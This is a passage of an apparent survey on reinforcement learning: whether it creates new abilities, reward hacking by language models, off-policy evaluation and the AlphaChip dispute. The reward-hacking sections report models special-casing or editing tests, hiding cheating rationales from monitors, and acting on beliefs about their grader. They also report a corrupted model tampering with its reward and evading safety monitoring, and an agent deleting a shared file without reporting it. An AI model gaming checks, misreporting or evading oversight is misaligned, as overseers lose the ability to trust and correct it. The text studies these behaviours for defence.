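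This is good evidence that ordinary training mostly made these models' existing solutions more frequent, and that it lost some rare ones. Falling entropy explains only part of the loss. Even when the trained model's output was made more random to match the base model's entropy, it solved fewer problems than the base model over many attempts. We can't tell from this design what longer training or different problems would achieve.

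NVIDIA's researchers tried longer training in ProRL and report that it could extend the range of problems a model solves. The gains eventually levelled off, which led them to try larger groups in BroRL. A longer run can show that an earlier limit came from stopping too soon, but not whether the model has learned something new, because nobody knows exactly what its original training data contained.

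Zhang and colleagues avoided that uncertainty by training small models from scratch on artificial problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length improved pass@1 but not pass@128. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could only occasionally solve, it raised pass@128 by as much as 42%, and the improvement extended to problems with 15 to 20. Starting with problems far too hard for the models didn't work. The models could learn to solve harder problems in a particular setting if 1% of the original training data used that setting, but 0.1% was too little.

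These results explain much of the disagreement. Yue and colleagues tested models on mathematics and code, which the base models had probably seen a lot of, while many studies that found new abilities used unfamiliar artificial tasks.

### Better steps and new combinations

A model can learn to solve long problems just by making fewer mistakes on each step. If each step succeeds 30% of the time, five in a row succeed 0.3⁵ = 0.24% of the time, compared with 17% if each step succeeds 70% of the time. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, trained models only on single steps in invented algebraic systems and tested them on problems with two to five steps. The models' accuracy on single steps predicted their success on longer problems well, although some individual skills got worse.

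Wang and colleagues call this a new ability because they count a problem as unsolvable if the model fails all 128 attempts. But a model with a 0.24% chance of solving a problem on each attempt would succeed at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92% of the time. Whether the ability counts as new therefore depends partly on how many attempts the researchers allow.

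Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, looked for new kinds of solution instead of counting attempts. They used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After training, models could handle more numbers and combine familiar operations in arrangements they had not practised. Arrangements that balanced the work between subtasks were easier to learn than long one-sided chains.

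Inventing a new method seems to be harder. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to solve arithmetic puzzles by working forwards, backwards or both. Reinforcement learning on longer puzzles then gave these results:

| Methods taught beforehand | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Forwards only | About 60% |
| Backwards only | About 50% |
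| Both | At least 95% |

The model that could already use both methods learned which to use for each type of puzzle. The other models improved at the one they could already use but never discovered the missing one. *OMEGA* (2025) also found large gains on practised skills and accuracy near zero in most tests that required a new strategy. Both results fit the theory, cited in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), that reinforcement learning often needs a base model that already produces good answers some of the time.

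The 2026 study of problem difficulty also identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were inactive early in training and active by the end, and interprets them as new. In November, Bangera and Gupta (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*. They followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 stages of training and found almost no change in how clearly its internal activity distinguished correct arithmetic from planted errors.

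That result covers only one small model and one kind of task, arithmetic. Pass@256 also rose in their test, from 94.5% to 96.9%, a difference of only three problems out of 128. Neither study can settle the question, because a model could improve by using the same internal features in a different order.

The same problem affects a finding described in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that calls the dispute unresolved. Training materially changed fewer than 3% of token choices, and the newly favoured token was always among the base model's top five. But small changes to individual choices can add up to a solution that the base model would never produce in practice. In an answer of 1,000 tokens, 3% is 30 choices. If the base model gave each favoured token a 10% chance, it would make all 30 choices once in 10³⁰ attempts, though it might reach the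 same answer by other routes.

Together, the experiments suggest that reinforcement learning makes known methods more reliable and can combine them to solve problems the model couldn't solve before. There is much less evidence that it produces methods unlike any the model has seen. Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and none tested the leading models of late 2026, so they don't show what those models can learn.

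### Use in released models

The dispute matters less to users. If training raises the chance of a correct answer from 2% to 90%, the user benefits even if the base model could have found that answer in 256 attempts, because without a checker the user would not know which attempt to trust.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes verifiable rewards as central to reasoning systems from 2024 to 2026. Krishnamurthy and colleagues attribute most of the recent progress in advanced reasoning and coding models to reinforcement learning. Verifiable rewards suit coding agents because software tests can supply them, as they did for part of the training of Cursor's Composer 2.5.

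Developers combine verifiable rewards with other training, so it is hard to tell how much these rewards contribute to a released model's performance. DeepSeek changed R1-Zero's method for its main model, R1, because R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. It first trained R1 on thousands of example conversations and added a reward for the share of words in the right language, although this reward slightly reduced performance. It later trained the model on selected answers and used reward models for helpfulness and safety. DeepSeek applied those preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

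## Finding and repairing rewards that language models exploit

A model can exploit a program that checks answers just as it can exploit a reward model, because the program measures only what its author thought to check. A model that writes millions of answers will probably write some that pass the check without doing the task, and training then makes those answers more common.

### How automatic graders go wrong

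The simplest flaw is a weak test. Suppose a model has to write a function that returns "true" for leap years, and the grader tests it on 2024, 2023 and 1900. The year 1900 was not a leap year, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

| Program | 2024 | 2023 | 1900 | Reward | 2028 (not tested) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True only for the year 2024 | Right | Right | Right | 1 | Wrong |
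| True for any year divisible by 4 | Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Right |

The first program special-cases the test, meaning it contains the expected answers instead of a method for finding them. Over a 400-year cycle, it gives the wrong answer for 96 years, while the second program, an honest attempt with one mistake, gives the wrong answer for three. GRPO would still reinforce the first and discourage the second. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) presents a set of programming problems on which agents could easily special-case the tests or edit the test files. Two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, both openly cheated on some of them.

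Tasks with no honest solution are worse than tasks that merely allow cheating. If a typing error in the grader marks 2023 as a leap year, a correct program fails and only one written to match the error passes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that training environments that allow or require cheating contribute disproportionately to bad behaviour in its models.

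Misconfigured tools can also give a model access to the answer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most exploits are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website or in the code's version history. When a language model grades answers, an answer can earn a higher score by being persuasive, much as flattery earned thumbs-up ratings before OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update.

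A reward can be flawed in how its parts combine, even when each part is sensible. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender's language model that reasons briefly before it writes a query. Rewarding quality alone raised the quality score from 65.5% to 73.2% but made the reasoning longer, so the developers added a penalty for length. At first, quality stayed high at 72.8% with a median of 6 tokens of reasoning. With more training, the share of answers containing any reasoning fell to 0.2%, and quality fell to 64.8%, slightly below its starting point. The penalty applied whether or not the query was good, so the model could gain reward by cutting reasoning that it needed. Rewarding brevity only when the query is good would remove that shortcut.

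### Why exploration finds the flaws

Suppose a model exploits a flawed grader in one answer out of 10,000. A developer who reads 100 answers before training has a 1% chance of seeing the exploit. A training run that samples 50,000 answers on tasks with that flaw has a 99.3% chance of producing it at least once, and the grader automatically gives it a high reward. The larger groups and looser clipping that help a model find rare correct answers also help it find rare exploits.

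Models are more likely to learn exploits on hard tasks. If one answer in a group passes by cheating and the rest fail honestly, GRPO reinforces the cheating answer as strongly as it would a rare correct one. GRPO would reinforce none of the answers if the rest had passed honestly, because all would have earned the same reward. An exploit that depends on a single token can spread from 0.1% of answers to more than half in 35 rounds, even with the usual clipping.

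*Reward Hacking Benchmark*, which tests agents that use tools, found that models that almost never cheated on its standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. OpenAI reports that complex forms of cheating became more common during a training run for one of its research models, and that training then reinforced them.

Models differ in their tendency to cheat as well as their ability to do it. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers fine-tuned two open models, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B, on examples of exploits and tested them on 13 new kinds. When prompted to look for exploits, both models found about 35% of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS cheated in about 25% of cases and Qwen in fewer than 5%. Qwen had also been slower to learn to cheat through reinforcement learning.

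A language model can also learn to exploit rewards without trial and error. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that training on documents that only discuss reward hacking can make a model do it more or less often.

### When cheating spreads

A coding model that special-cases tests wastes its users' time. The more serious concern is that learning to cheat may change how a model behaves elsewhere. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a study Anthropic published in November 2025 as evidence that training on overt reward hacking increases misconduct in situations unlike the training tasks. They attribute this to the model coming to treat the grader's approval as a goal separate from doing the task.

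Inoculation prompting, a partial remedy from that study and others, openly permits the shortcut in the training prompt. A model that takes the shortcut is no longer disobeying its instructions, so training reinforces disobedience less. This reduces the spread of unwanted behaviour but can still leave some of it.

Anthropic repeated the test in August 2026 with flaws from its own training. It deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that models had exploited in earlier runs or that reviewers had found exploitable. The resulting model was strongly inclined to seek high scores, even through potentially harmful actions. In simulations, it tampered with its own reward, attacked computer systems outside its task and tried to get around safety monitoring. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of Anthropic's released models.

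The comparison with the earlier version of the same model is good evidence that flawed environments caused the change. It is weaker evidence about ordinary training, in which most environments are sound. Another language model simulated the results of every action, and Anthropic's summary does not include rates of misconduct. Anthropic also found that adding environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce the effect.

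### Does a model follow its grader?

As long as a grader rewards the right things, a model that aims for a high score behaves like one that does what its developers intend. In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about its grader. They call the tendency to act on such beliefs reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking because a model can learn one narrow trick without any concept of a grader, and because a reward-seeking model behaves well when it believes the grader rewards good behavior.

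The researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers behaviour X, while another authority, such as the developer's leadership, prefers its opposite. The other copy's documents swap the two preferences. The measure is

gap = rate of X when the grader prefers X − rate of X when the grader prefers the opposite.

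The gap is positive if behaviour follows the grader, negative if it follows the other authority, and close to zero if the documents make no difference. Changing only the grader's preference would not work, because a model might follow that preference to help users, assuming they want the same thing.

Højmark and colleagues applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run for capabilities that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but can only complete its coding task by using it.

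| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint could therefore look very honest or very dishonest, depending on which behavior it predicted the grader would reward. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

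The researchers also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, and averaged the results over 14 coding tests. The gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while gaps between other pairs of authorities changed little. This suggests that the later checkpoints were not just better at absorbing documents. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests, but results on the other two were mixed.

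To check their method, Højmark and colleagues measured two open models that another group had trained to reward-hack. For one coding preference, the average gap rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

An earlier 2026 study found that explicit reasoning about graders increased during the same o3 run. But in Højmark and colleagues' targeted tests, the early and late checkpoints mentioned the grader at almost the same rate, in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Counting these mentions alone would not have revealed the large difference in the two checkpoints' behaviour.

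These results come from one training run of an old model and don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The invented documents may also have shifted behaviour in other ways, since both sets made the early checkpoint break fewer promises than before. Still, the experiment shows why reward-seeking is hard to train away. A model that correctly guesses what its grader will reward gets the same high reward as a model with the intended goal, so the two can't be distinguished by their rewards.

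### Anthropic's rollback and audit

In February 2026, Anthropic found signs of reward hacking in the reinforcement learning run for Claude Mythos Preview. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, including on tasks that never mentioned one. It had probably learned this in environments whose prompts mentioned a reviewer.

The model also exploited an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers and caveats. Anthropic does not publish the formula, but a simple one shows how this could happen. Suppose an answer earns 0.1 points for each limitation it lists. An answer with three real limitations earns 0.3 points for listing them, and 1.2 if it also lists nine trivial ones. The longer list quadruples the honesty score but makes the answer less informative, because the reader has to find the three limitations that matter among twelve. Deducting points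 for irrelevant caveats would help, but the grader would need to identify which ones are relevant.

Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments. But by spring, the company was producing new environments faster than it could check them. It also discovered that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's visible reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software behind them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repairs.

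More interruptions followed in the summer, after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that models under test had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's pause.

| Company | What it stopped in 2026 | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Changes to training environments, from April | About a month |
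| Anthropic | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models, in summer | Several weeks, with some still paused on August 31 |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, in summer | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on August 26 |

Only the April freeze was mainly about flawed rewards. The summer pauses were mostly for security and monitoring, although both companies say they were also trying to reduce reward hacking.

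Anthropic suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents and that the flaws it missed contributed to the ones that occurred. Its 80-environment experiment makes this plausible but does not test it directly, because the released models differ from the deliberately corrupted one in much more than the quality of their environments.

### Auditing, repairing and retraining

Flaws are easiest to find before training, when an engineer can run a correct solution and a useless one through each grader. If the correct solution fails, the task is broken, and if the useless one passes, the test is too weak. The *Reward Hacking Benchmark* provides good evidence for fixing the flaws that such checks find. Simple changes that made its environments harder to exploit cut the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents completed as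 many tasks as before.

Audits miss some flawed environments, partly because human reviewers sometimes dismiss correct warnings as false alarms, as Anthropic found. Suppose 100 of 1,000 environments are flawed, an automatic check flags 90 of them, and reviewers wrongly dismiss a fifth of those flags. Then 28 flawed environments stay in training, 10 because the check missed them and 18 because reviewers dismissed the flags.

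Developers can expose some of the remaining flaws by including tasks that have no solution, since any pass on such a task proves that the model has exploited a flaw in the grader. These tasks can also teach a model to stop if the grader rewards it for accurately reporting that the task is broken. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward such reports, after finding that tasks its models had never solved contributed substantially to the summer's misconduct. It has not yet published results that isolate the effect.

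Rewards for stopping need to be set carefully, as Cursor found when Composer avoided risky edits by asking questions. If a solution earned 1 point and any report that a task is broken earned 0.3, a model would score higher on average by reporting the task as broken whenever its chance of solving it was below 30%. A safer rule gives the report 1 point if the task is unsolvable and nothing if it is solvable. Under this rule, a model that would solve the task 20% of the time if it were solvable does better to keep trying, unless the chance that the task is broken is above one in six. The rule works only if cheating on an unsolvable task earns nothing.

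Someone has to read transcripts during training, because a graph of rewards would not have shown problems like Anthropic's notes to "the reviewer". Language models can do most of the reading. Gabor and colleagues found that a model acting as judge was very good at detecting clear cases of cheating, and that extra hidden tests added little. OpenAI now requires automatic monitoring of all tool-using reinforcement learning for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors.

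Asking a model whether it cheated is less useful than reading its reasoning. In experiments by Britain's AI Security Institute, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Reading the reasoning is also incomplete, since only 72% of cheating episodes in the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* included an explicit rationale.

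When a transcript reveals an exploit, developers can repair the environment or remove it. Removal is quicker but loses a training task, often a hard one from which the model could still have learned. Either way, the model keeps what it has already learned from the flaw. Further training may remove the habit only where the new grader can detect it, which is a reason to return to an earlier checkpoint, as Anthropic did in February. Anthropic does not report a comparison with continued training on the repaired environments, so the evidence for returning is one case and a reasonable argument. Returning also discards more training the later developers notice the flaw, and while a loss of three days is tolerable, a loss of three months might not be.

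### The risk in penalising visible reasoning

Models often write out a plan to cheat before carrying it out. Penalising reasoning that contains such a plan can teach a model to cheat without writing the plan down. Suppose that passing the test earns 1 point, an honest attempt passes 20% of the time, cheating always passes, and the penalty is 2 points. An honest attempt then earns 0.2 on average, cheating with a written plan earns −1, and cheating without one earns 1. A model that stumbles on the last option will learn to use it, and the developers lose their best way of noticing the cheating.

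Anthropic tries to keep the visible reasoning out of its rewards for this reason, and it added technical safeguards after the accidental cases. Its post describes the danger as a concern but does not measure how much concealment those runs caused.

Filtering training data can teach a model to hide its reasons for cheating, even if nobody penalises it for stating them. Suppose a monitor reads the reasoning behind 100 successful cheats and developers discard the 72 that state a rationale. Training then reinforces the other 28, which favours cheating without a stated rationale. When Anthropic built a classifier to monitor its higher-risk training environments, it modified the design to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the classifier. The safest way to use a transcript that reveals cheating is to find and repair the flaw in the environment, because this removes the reward for cheating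 whether or not the model states its rationale.

Even untouched reasoning can omit a model's awareness of a grader. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected such awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned a grader.

### How often current models cheat

The newest comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security startup Gray Swan, which in December 2026 listed how often agents based on 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks. The table adds figures reported in InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

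| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The range is so wide that cheating must be avoidable in reinforcement learning at the current scale. The table does not show which training choices made the difference. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them.

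The definition of cheating in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) is broad, covering tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it. That is careless or worse, but it is a different fault from special-casing a test.

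AISI's earlier tests found higher rates of cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, with 475 runs per model. The differences between the three GPT models could be due to chance. AISI used cybersecurity challenges with strict limits, while Gray Swan tested different models on ordinary tasks, so the results don't show that OpenAI cut cheating from 12.6% to about 1% in a few months.

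The chance that a given user's agent will cheat depends on its task, so it can differ from both sets of figures. Gray Swan's rate is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%. The relevant rate for a company whose work resembles that one scenario would be 100%.

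## Measuring whether the deployed system beats what it replaced

To find out whether a new policy will do better than the incumbent on a company's own work, engineers usually first estimate its value from existing logs, then try it on a small share of traffic, run a controlled comparison with the incumbent, and keep measuring after launch. A benchmark average can't replace these steps because it doesn't measure performance on that company's work. Estimates from logs are inexpensive and harm nobody, but they can be badly wrong, so they are better for rejecting poor candidates than for proving that one is an improvement.

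### Three estimates from the same logs

A fitted model predicts the reward of each action, and engineers average its predictions over the actions that the new policy would choose. In a sequential problem, the model has to predict the whole return. Fitted-Q evaluation does this by repeatedly training a network Q so that

Q(s, a) ≈ r + γ Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′),

where s′ is the next state in the log, π is the new policy and the sum covers the possible next actions. The estimate fails when the new policy leads to situations that the log barely contains. The network has to guess there, and each guess affects the values of earlier steps.

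Reweighting multiplies the logged rewards by their importance weights, so it needs no model. Besides missing actions that the old policy never tried, it fails if the recorded propensities are wrong or, especially in long sequences, if a few episodes get nearly all the weight. Engineers can check for the last problem by calculating the effective sample size:

(Σw)² / Σw².

Ten episodes with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one has a weight of 91 and the other nine have weights of 1, the effective sample size is 1.2.

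The combined estimate, called doubly robust, starts from the model's prediction and uses reweighting only to correct the model's errors. For single decisions, it is the average over logged visits of

Σ π(a) r̂(a) + [π(aᵢ) / β(aᵢ)] · (rᵢ − r̂(aᵢ)),

where r̂ is the model's prediction, β is the old policy, and aᵢ and rᵢ are the action and reward on visit i. If the old policy tried every relevant action, this is right on average when either the model or the propensities are right.

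Suppose a shop's old policy offered a discount to 20% of visitors and the new one would offer it to everyone. A visit with a discount really earns 4 yuan on average, but the model predicts 3. Each discounted visit has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and each full-price visit has a weight of zero. Here are the estimates from three possible logs of ten visits:

| Discounted visits in the log | Fitted model | Reweighting | Combined |
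|---|---|---|---|
| One, earning 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Two, earning 2 and 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Three, earning 2, 4 and 6 | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

The combined estimate varies less than the reweighted estimate because the large weights multiply only the model's errors, not the whole profit. It does badly when the model is poor and the weights are extreme, because little data is then available to correct a large error.

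### Ranking six pricing policies

Rawat tested these estimators in a simulated market, where each policy's true value can be measured. A firm serves 40 customers in turn and offers each customer one of six discounts, from 0% to 25%. Customers compare their discount with the firm's average discount so far, so frequent discounts make later ones less attractive.

The estimators ranked six policies: no discount, a fixed 5%, a fixed 10%, random discounts, a short-sighted policy that maximises immediate profit, and a policy trained offline. Offering no discount was best, with a value of 3.95, and the short-sighted policy was worst, with 3.61. Each log held 500 episodes. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true values and, in brackets, the value lost by choosing the top-ranked policy.

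| Estimator | Log of random discounts | Log of the short-sighted policy | Log of seven past policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted model | −0.04 (0.21) | −0.33 (0.25) | 0.70 (0.04) |
| Reweighting | −0.30 (0.27) | −0.65 (0.33) | 0.03 (0.27) |
| Combined | 0.05 (0.18) | −0.17 (0.18) | 0.42 (0.07) |

Picking one of the six policies at random would lose 0.20 on average, so the fitted model did no better than chance with the log of random discounts. With the short-sighted policy's log, the model on average rated the worst policy above the best. It valued the short-sighted policy, the worst of the six, almost correctly at about 3.64, but valued the best policy at only 3.42.

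The random log contains every discount many times, but not every situation. If the six discounts are evenly spaced, random choices average 12.5%, and after 20 customers the average discount lies between about 9% and 16% in 95% of episodes. The no-discount policy, which in this test still chose at random 30% of the time, keeps the average near 4%. The random log therefore has little data on how customers behave when discounts have long been rare. In Rawat's simulation, 75% of the best policy's visits were to situations with a lower average discount than 99% of those in the random log.

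The log of seven past policies covered these situations because some of those policies had discounted heavily and others hardly at all. Part of its advantage comes from the fact that the seven included close copies of four of the candidates, including the best one. But the fitted model also accurately valued the offline-trained policy, which was not among the seven. The simulation covers only one invented market, but it gives companies a good reason to keep logs from old policies and to check which situations a new policy would reach before trusting its estimated value.

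### From a small trial to a controlled comparison

A policy that looks good on the logs next gets a small share of live traffic. A trial of this size can detect serious harm but usually not a realistic gain. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 16σ² / δ²

users, where σ² is the variance of the outcome. If 5% of users buy something, σ² is 0.0475. Detecting a 10% relative change in purchases takes about 30,000 users per group, while detecting a 1% change takes about 3 million. Rawat finds that documented gains over established systems are typically one or two percent.

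Randomly assigning users to the old and new systems is the best design when one user's treatment has little effect on another's results. Other designs suit cases where that effect is large, or where the law or a shortage of units to assign rules out randomization.

| Domain | Suitable design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations and notifications | Randomly assigned users | Both groups may benefit from what one system learns |
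| Ride-hailing | The whole city alternates between systems, as at DiDi | Drivers' positions carry over after a switch |
| Building cooling | One plant alternates between controllers, as with BCOOLER | Weather and stored heat differ between periods |
| Retail prices | Matched or randomly assigned products, as at Tmall | Customers can switch between products |
| A few hotels | Synthetic control, as in the Shanghai pilot | The hotels' earlier relationship may not last |

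Customers switching between products can make a useless policy look good. If a learned policy cuts the price of one shampoo, 100 yuan of sales may shift to it from a matched shampoo in the control group. The gain and the loss add up to a 200 yuan difference between the two products, although the shop's total sales haven't changed.

A synthetic control averages several untreated units, with weights chosen so that the average matches the treated unit's past. Suppose a hotel earned 100 yuan per room before a pilot, while two hotels outside the pilot earned 80 and 120, an average of 100. During the pilot, those two earn 84 and 126, an average of 105, and the pilot hotel earns 117. The pilot hotel's estimated gain is then about 11%, not the 17% found by comparing it only with its own past.

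### AlphaChip and its rivals

Chip design seems to allow an easier comparison, because engineers can give the same design to several methods. AlphaChip, Google's reinforcement learning system for arranging components on a chip, shows how much still depends on the baseline and the measure. It starts with an empty grid and places large components, such as memory arrays, one at a time. Another program arranges clusters of the much smaller components, and AlphaChip then receives a single reward:

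r = −(wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion).

Density measures how tightly packed the components are, and congestion measures how crowded the routes for the wires are. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) used these weights in *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, on the advice of Google engineers. All three terms are quick estimates. The reward doesn't measure the finished layout's wiring, its power use or whether signals arrive within the clock cycle, which are what designers ultimately care about.

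Google's 2021 paper in *Nature* reported that AlphaChip, its reinforcement learning system, produced chip layouts in under six hours that were as good as or better than human ones, and better than those of two older methods. One of those methods was simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck. In *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, Markov (2024) argues that Google's version of annealing was weak and that better versions beat AlphaChip. Markov also objects that Google tested mostly on private designs, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

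In *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) respond for AlphaChip's developers. They say Markov did not disclose that he co-authored one of the two studies behind the critique, and that he works for Synopsys, which sells competing tools. Their objections to the other, an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues, are more technical. By November 2025, Cheng and colleagues had repeated their tests with changes that address most of these objections.

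| Objection to the earlier test | Change in the later test |
|---|---|
| AlphaChip had not practised on other designs | Used Google's own pre-trained version |
| 26 programs gathered experience, instead of 512 | Used 256 programs and allowed more time |
| Training stopped too early | Trained for twice as many rounds as Google suggests |
| The chip technology was old (45 and 12 nanometres) | Added 7-nanometre designs |

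The later test covered three processor designs, each in three technologies. Annealing produced shorter wiring than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of the nine cases, while AlphaChip did better on total timing violations in six. A commercial tool produced the shortest wiring in eight. The results for one 7-nanometre design, BlackParrot, show the problem with the reward. Lower is better in every column.

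| Method | Cost that AlphaChip minimises | Finished wiring (metres) | Worst signal delay past the deadline (picoseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.91 | 8.9 | 201 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.81 | 7.3 | 120 |
| Human expert | 1.19 | 6.5 | 89 |

The human layout is best on both results that matter, although it scores worst on AlphaChip's measure. Annealing scores better than AlphaChip on that measure, so a better proxy alone might not have been enough in this case.

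Cheng and colleagues also compared 30 good AlphaChip layouts of another design. The rank correlation between the proxy score and the length of the finished wiring was 0.40, which means that the layout with the better proxy score had shorter wiring in 70% of pairs. For the worst signal delay, the correlation was 0.05, or 52.5% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance. Goldie and colleagues had objected to a similar analysis in the earlier study because it left out layouts with poor proxy scores. Leaving them out probably lowers the correlation, but a designer choosing between good layouts needs a proxy that ranks those layouts correctly.

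These tests are strong evidence against the claim that the published method generally beats good alternatives. They are weaker evidence about what Google uses now, because none of the designs came from Google's AI chips, and Cheng and colleagues deliberately left out a newer program that Google recommends for placing small components.

### Use in products and superiority

Goldie and colleagues report 10 AlphaChip layouts in the TPU v5e, one of Google's AI chips, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the generation after that. Seven more went into the Axion processor. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, the chip company MediaTek has extended the method for its own chips.

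Markov suggests that Google may be using an inferior in-house tool on parts of the chip that don't limit its speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd, because TPUs are worth far more to Google than a research paper, and say it took a long time to win the chip designers' trust. Their argument is plausible, and the growing number of layouts suggests that the designers find AlphaChip useful, but that number doesn't show that AlphaChip is better than the alternatives. If engineers try two methods on each of 100 blocks and keep the better layout, a method that loses on 75 blocks will still supply 25 of the layouts in the finished chip.

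Google's best evidence that AlphaChip outperforms commercial tools is a blind test from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. Engineers ranked the layouts by their final measurements, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one tool by 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties. The test was well designed because it used final measurements instead of the proxy and hid which method produced each layout. But the results come from AlphaChip's developers, Goldie and colleagues, who say that software licences prevent them from publishing the comparison.

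*Nature* attached a warning to the paper in September 2023 while it investigated the performance claims. A year later, it removed the warning and published an addendum by the Google researchers. *Nature* had upheld the paper, but without the missing comparison. Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outside researchers as of November 2025, and Google did not provide benchmarks when *Communications of the ACM* asked for them.

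The dispute remains unresolved in 2026, but research and investment have continued. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) describes a method that learns its reward from expert layouts, because a simple formula misses much of what makes a layout good. AlphaChip's developers have founded a company, Ricursive, which was valued at $4 billion after its first major funding round, according to Huxiu's *RSI 的新闭环* (2026). That valuation reflects investors' expectations and isn't evidence of whose layouts are better.

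### When to retrain

A policy that makes decisions every day can lose its advantage over the system it replaced, unlike a finished chip layout, which stays the same. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026) gives four reasons. The policy's own actions change its surroundings, as when recommendations alter users' tastes. Outside conditions change, as when machines wear out. The company may change its goals, and the policy encounters situations that its training did not include.

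A company can detect this drift by keeping a small random share of traffic on the old system. Suppose revenue under the learned policy rises by 8% from November to December, while revenue under the old system rises by 10%. The learned policy has lost about 1.8% relative to the old system, but comparing total revenue in the two months would hide the loss.

How often to retrain depends on how fast the advantage shrinks and how much retraining costs. Suppose that each week without retraining lowers weekly revenue by a further 0.1%, and that training and testing a new version costs 0.8% of a week's revenue. If the company retrains every T weeks, its average weekly cost is about

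0.05T + 0.8/T

percent of revenue. This is lowest at four weeks, when it comes to 0.4%. Retraining every week would cost 0.85%, and every 12 weeks about 0.67%. Alibaba retrains its inventory policy roughly every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data, according to Rawat, while BCOOLER retrained daily.

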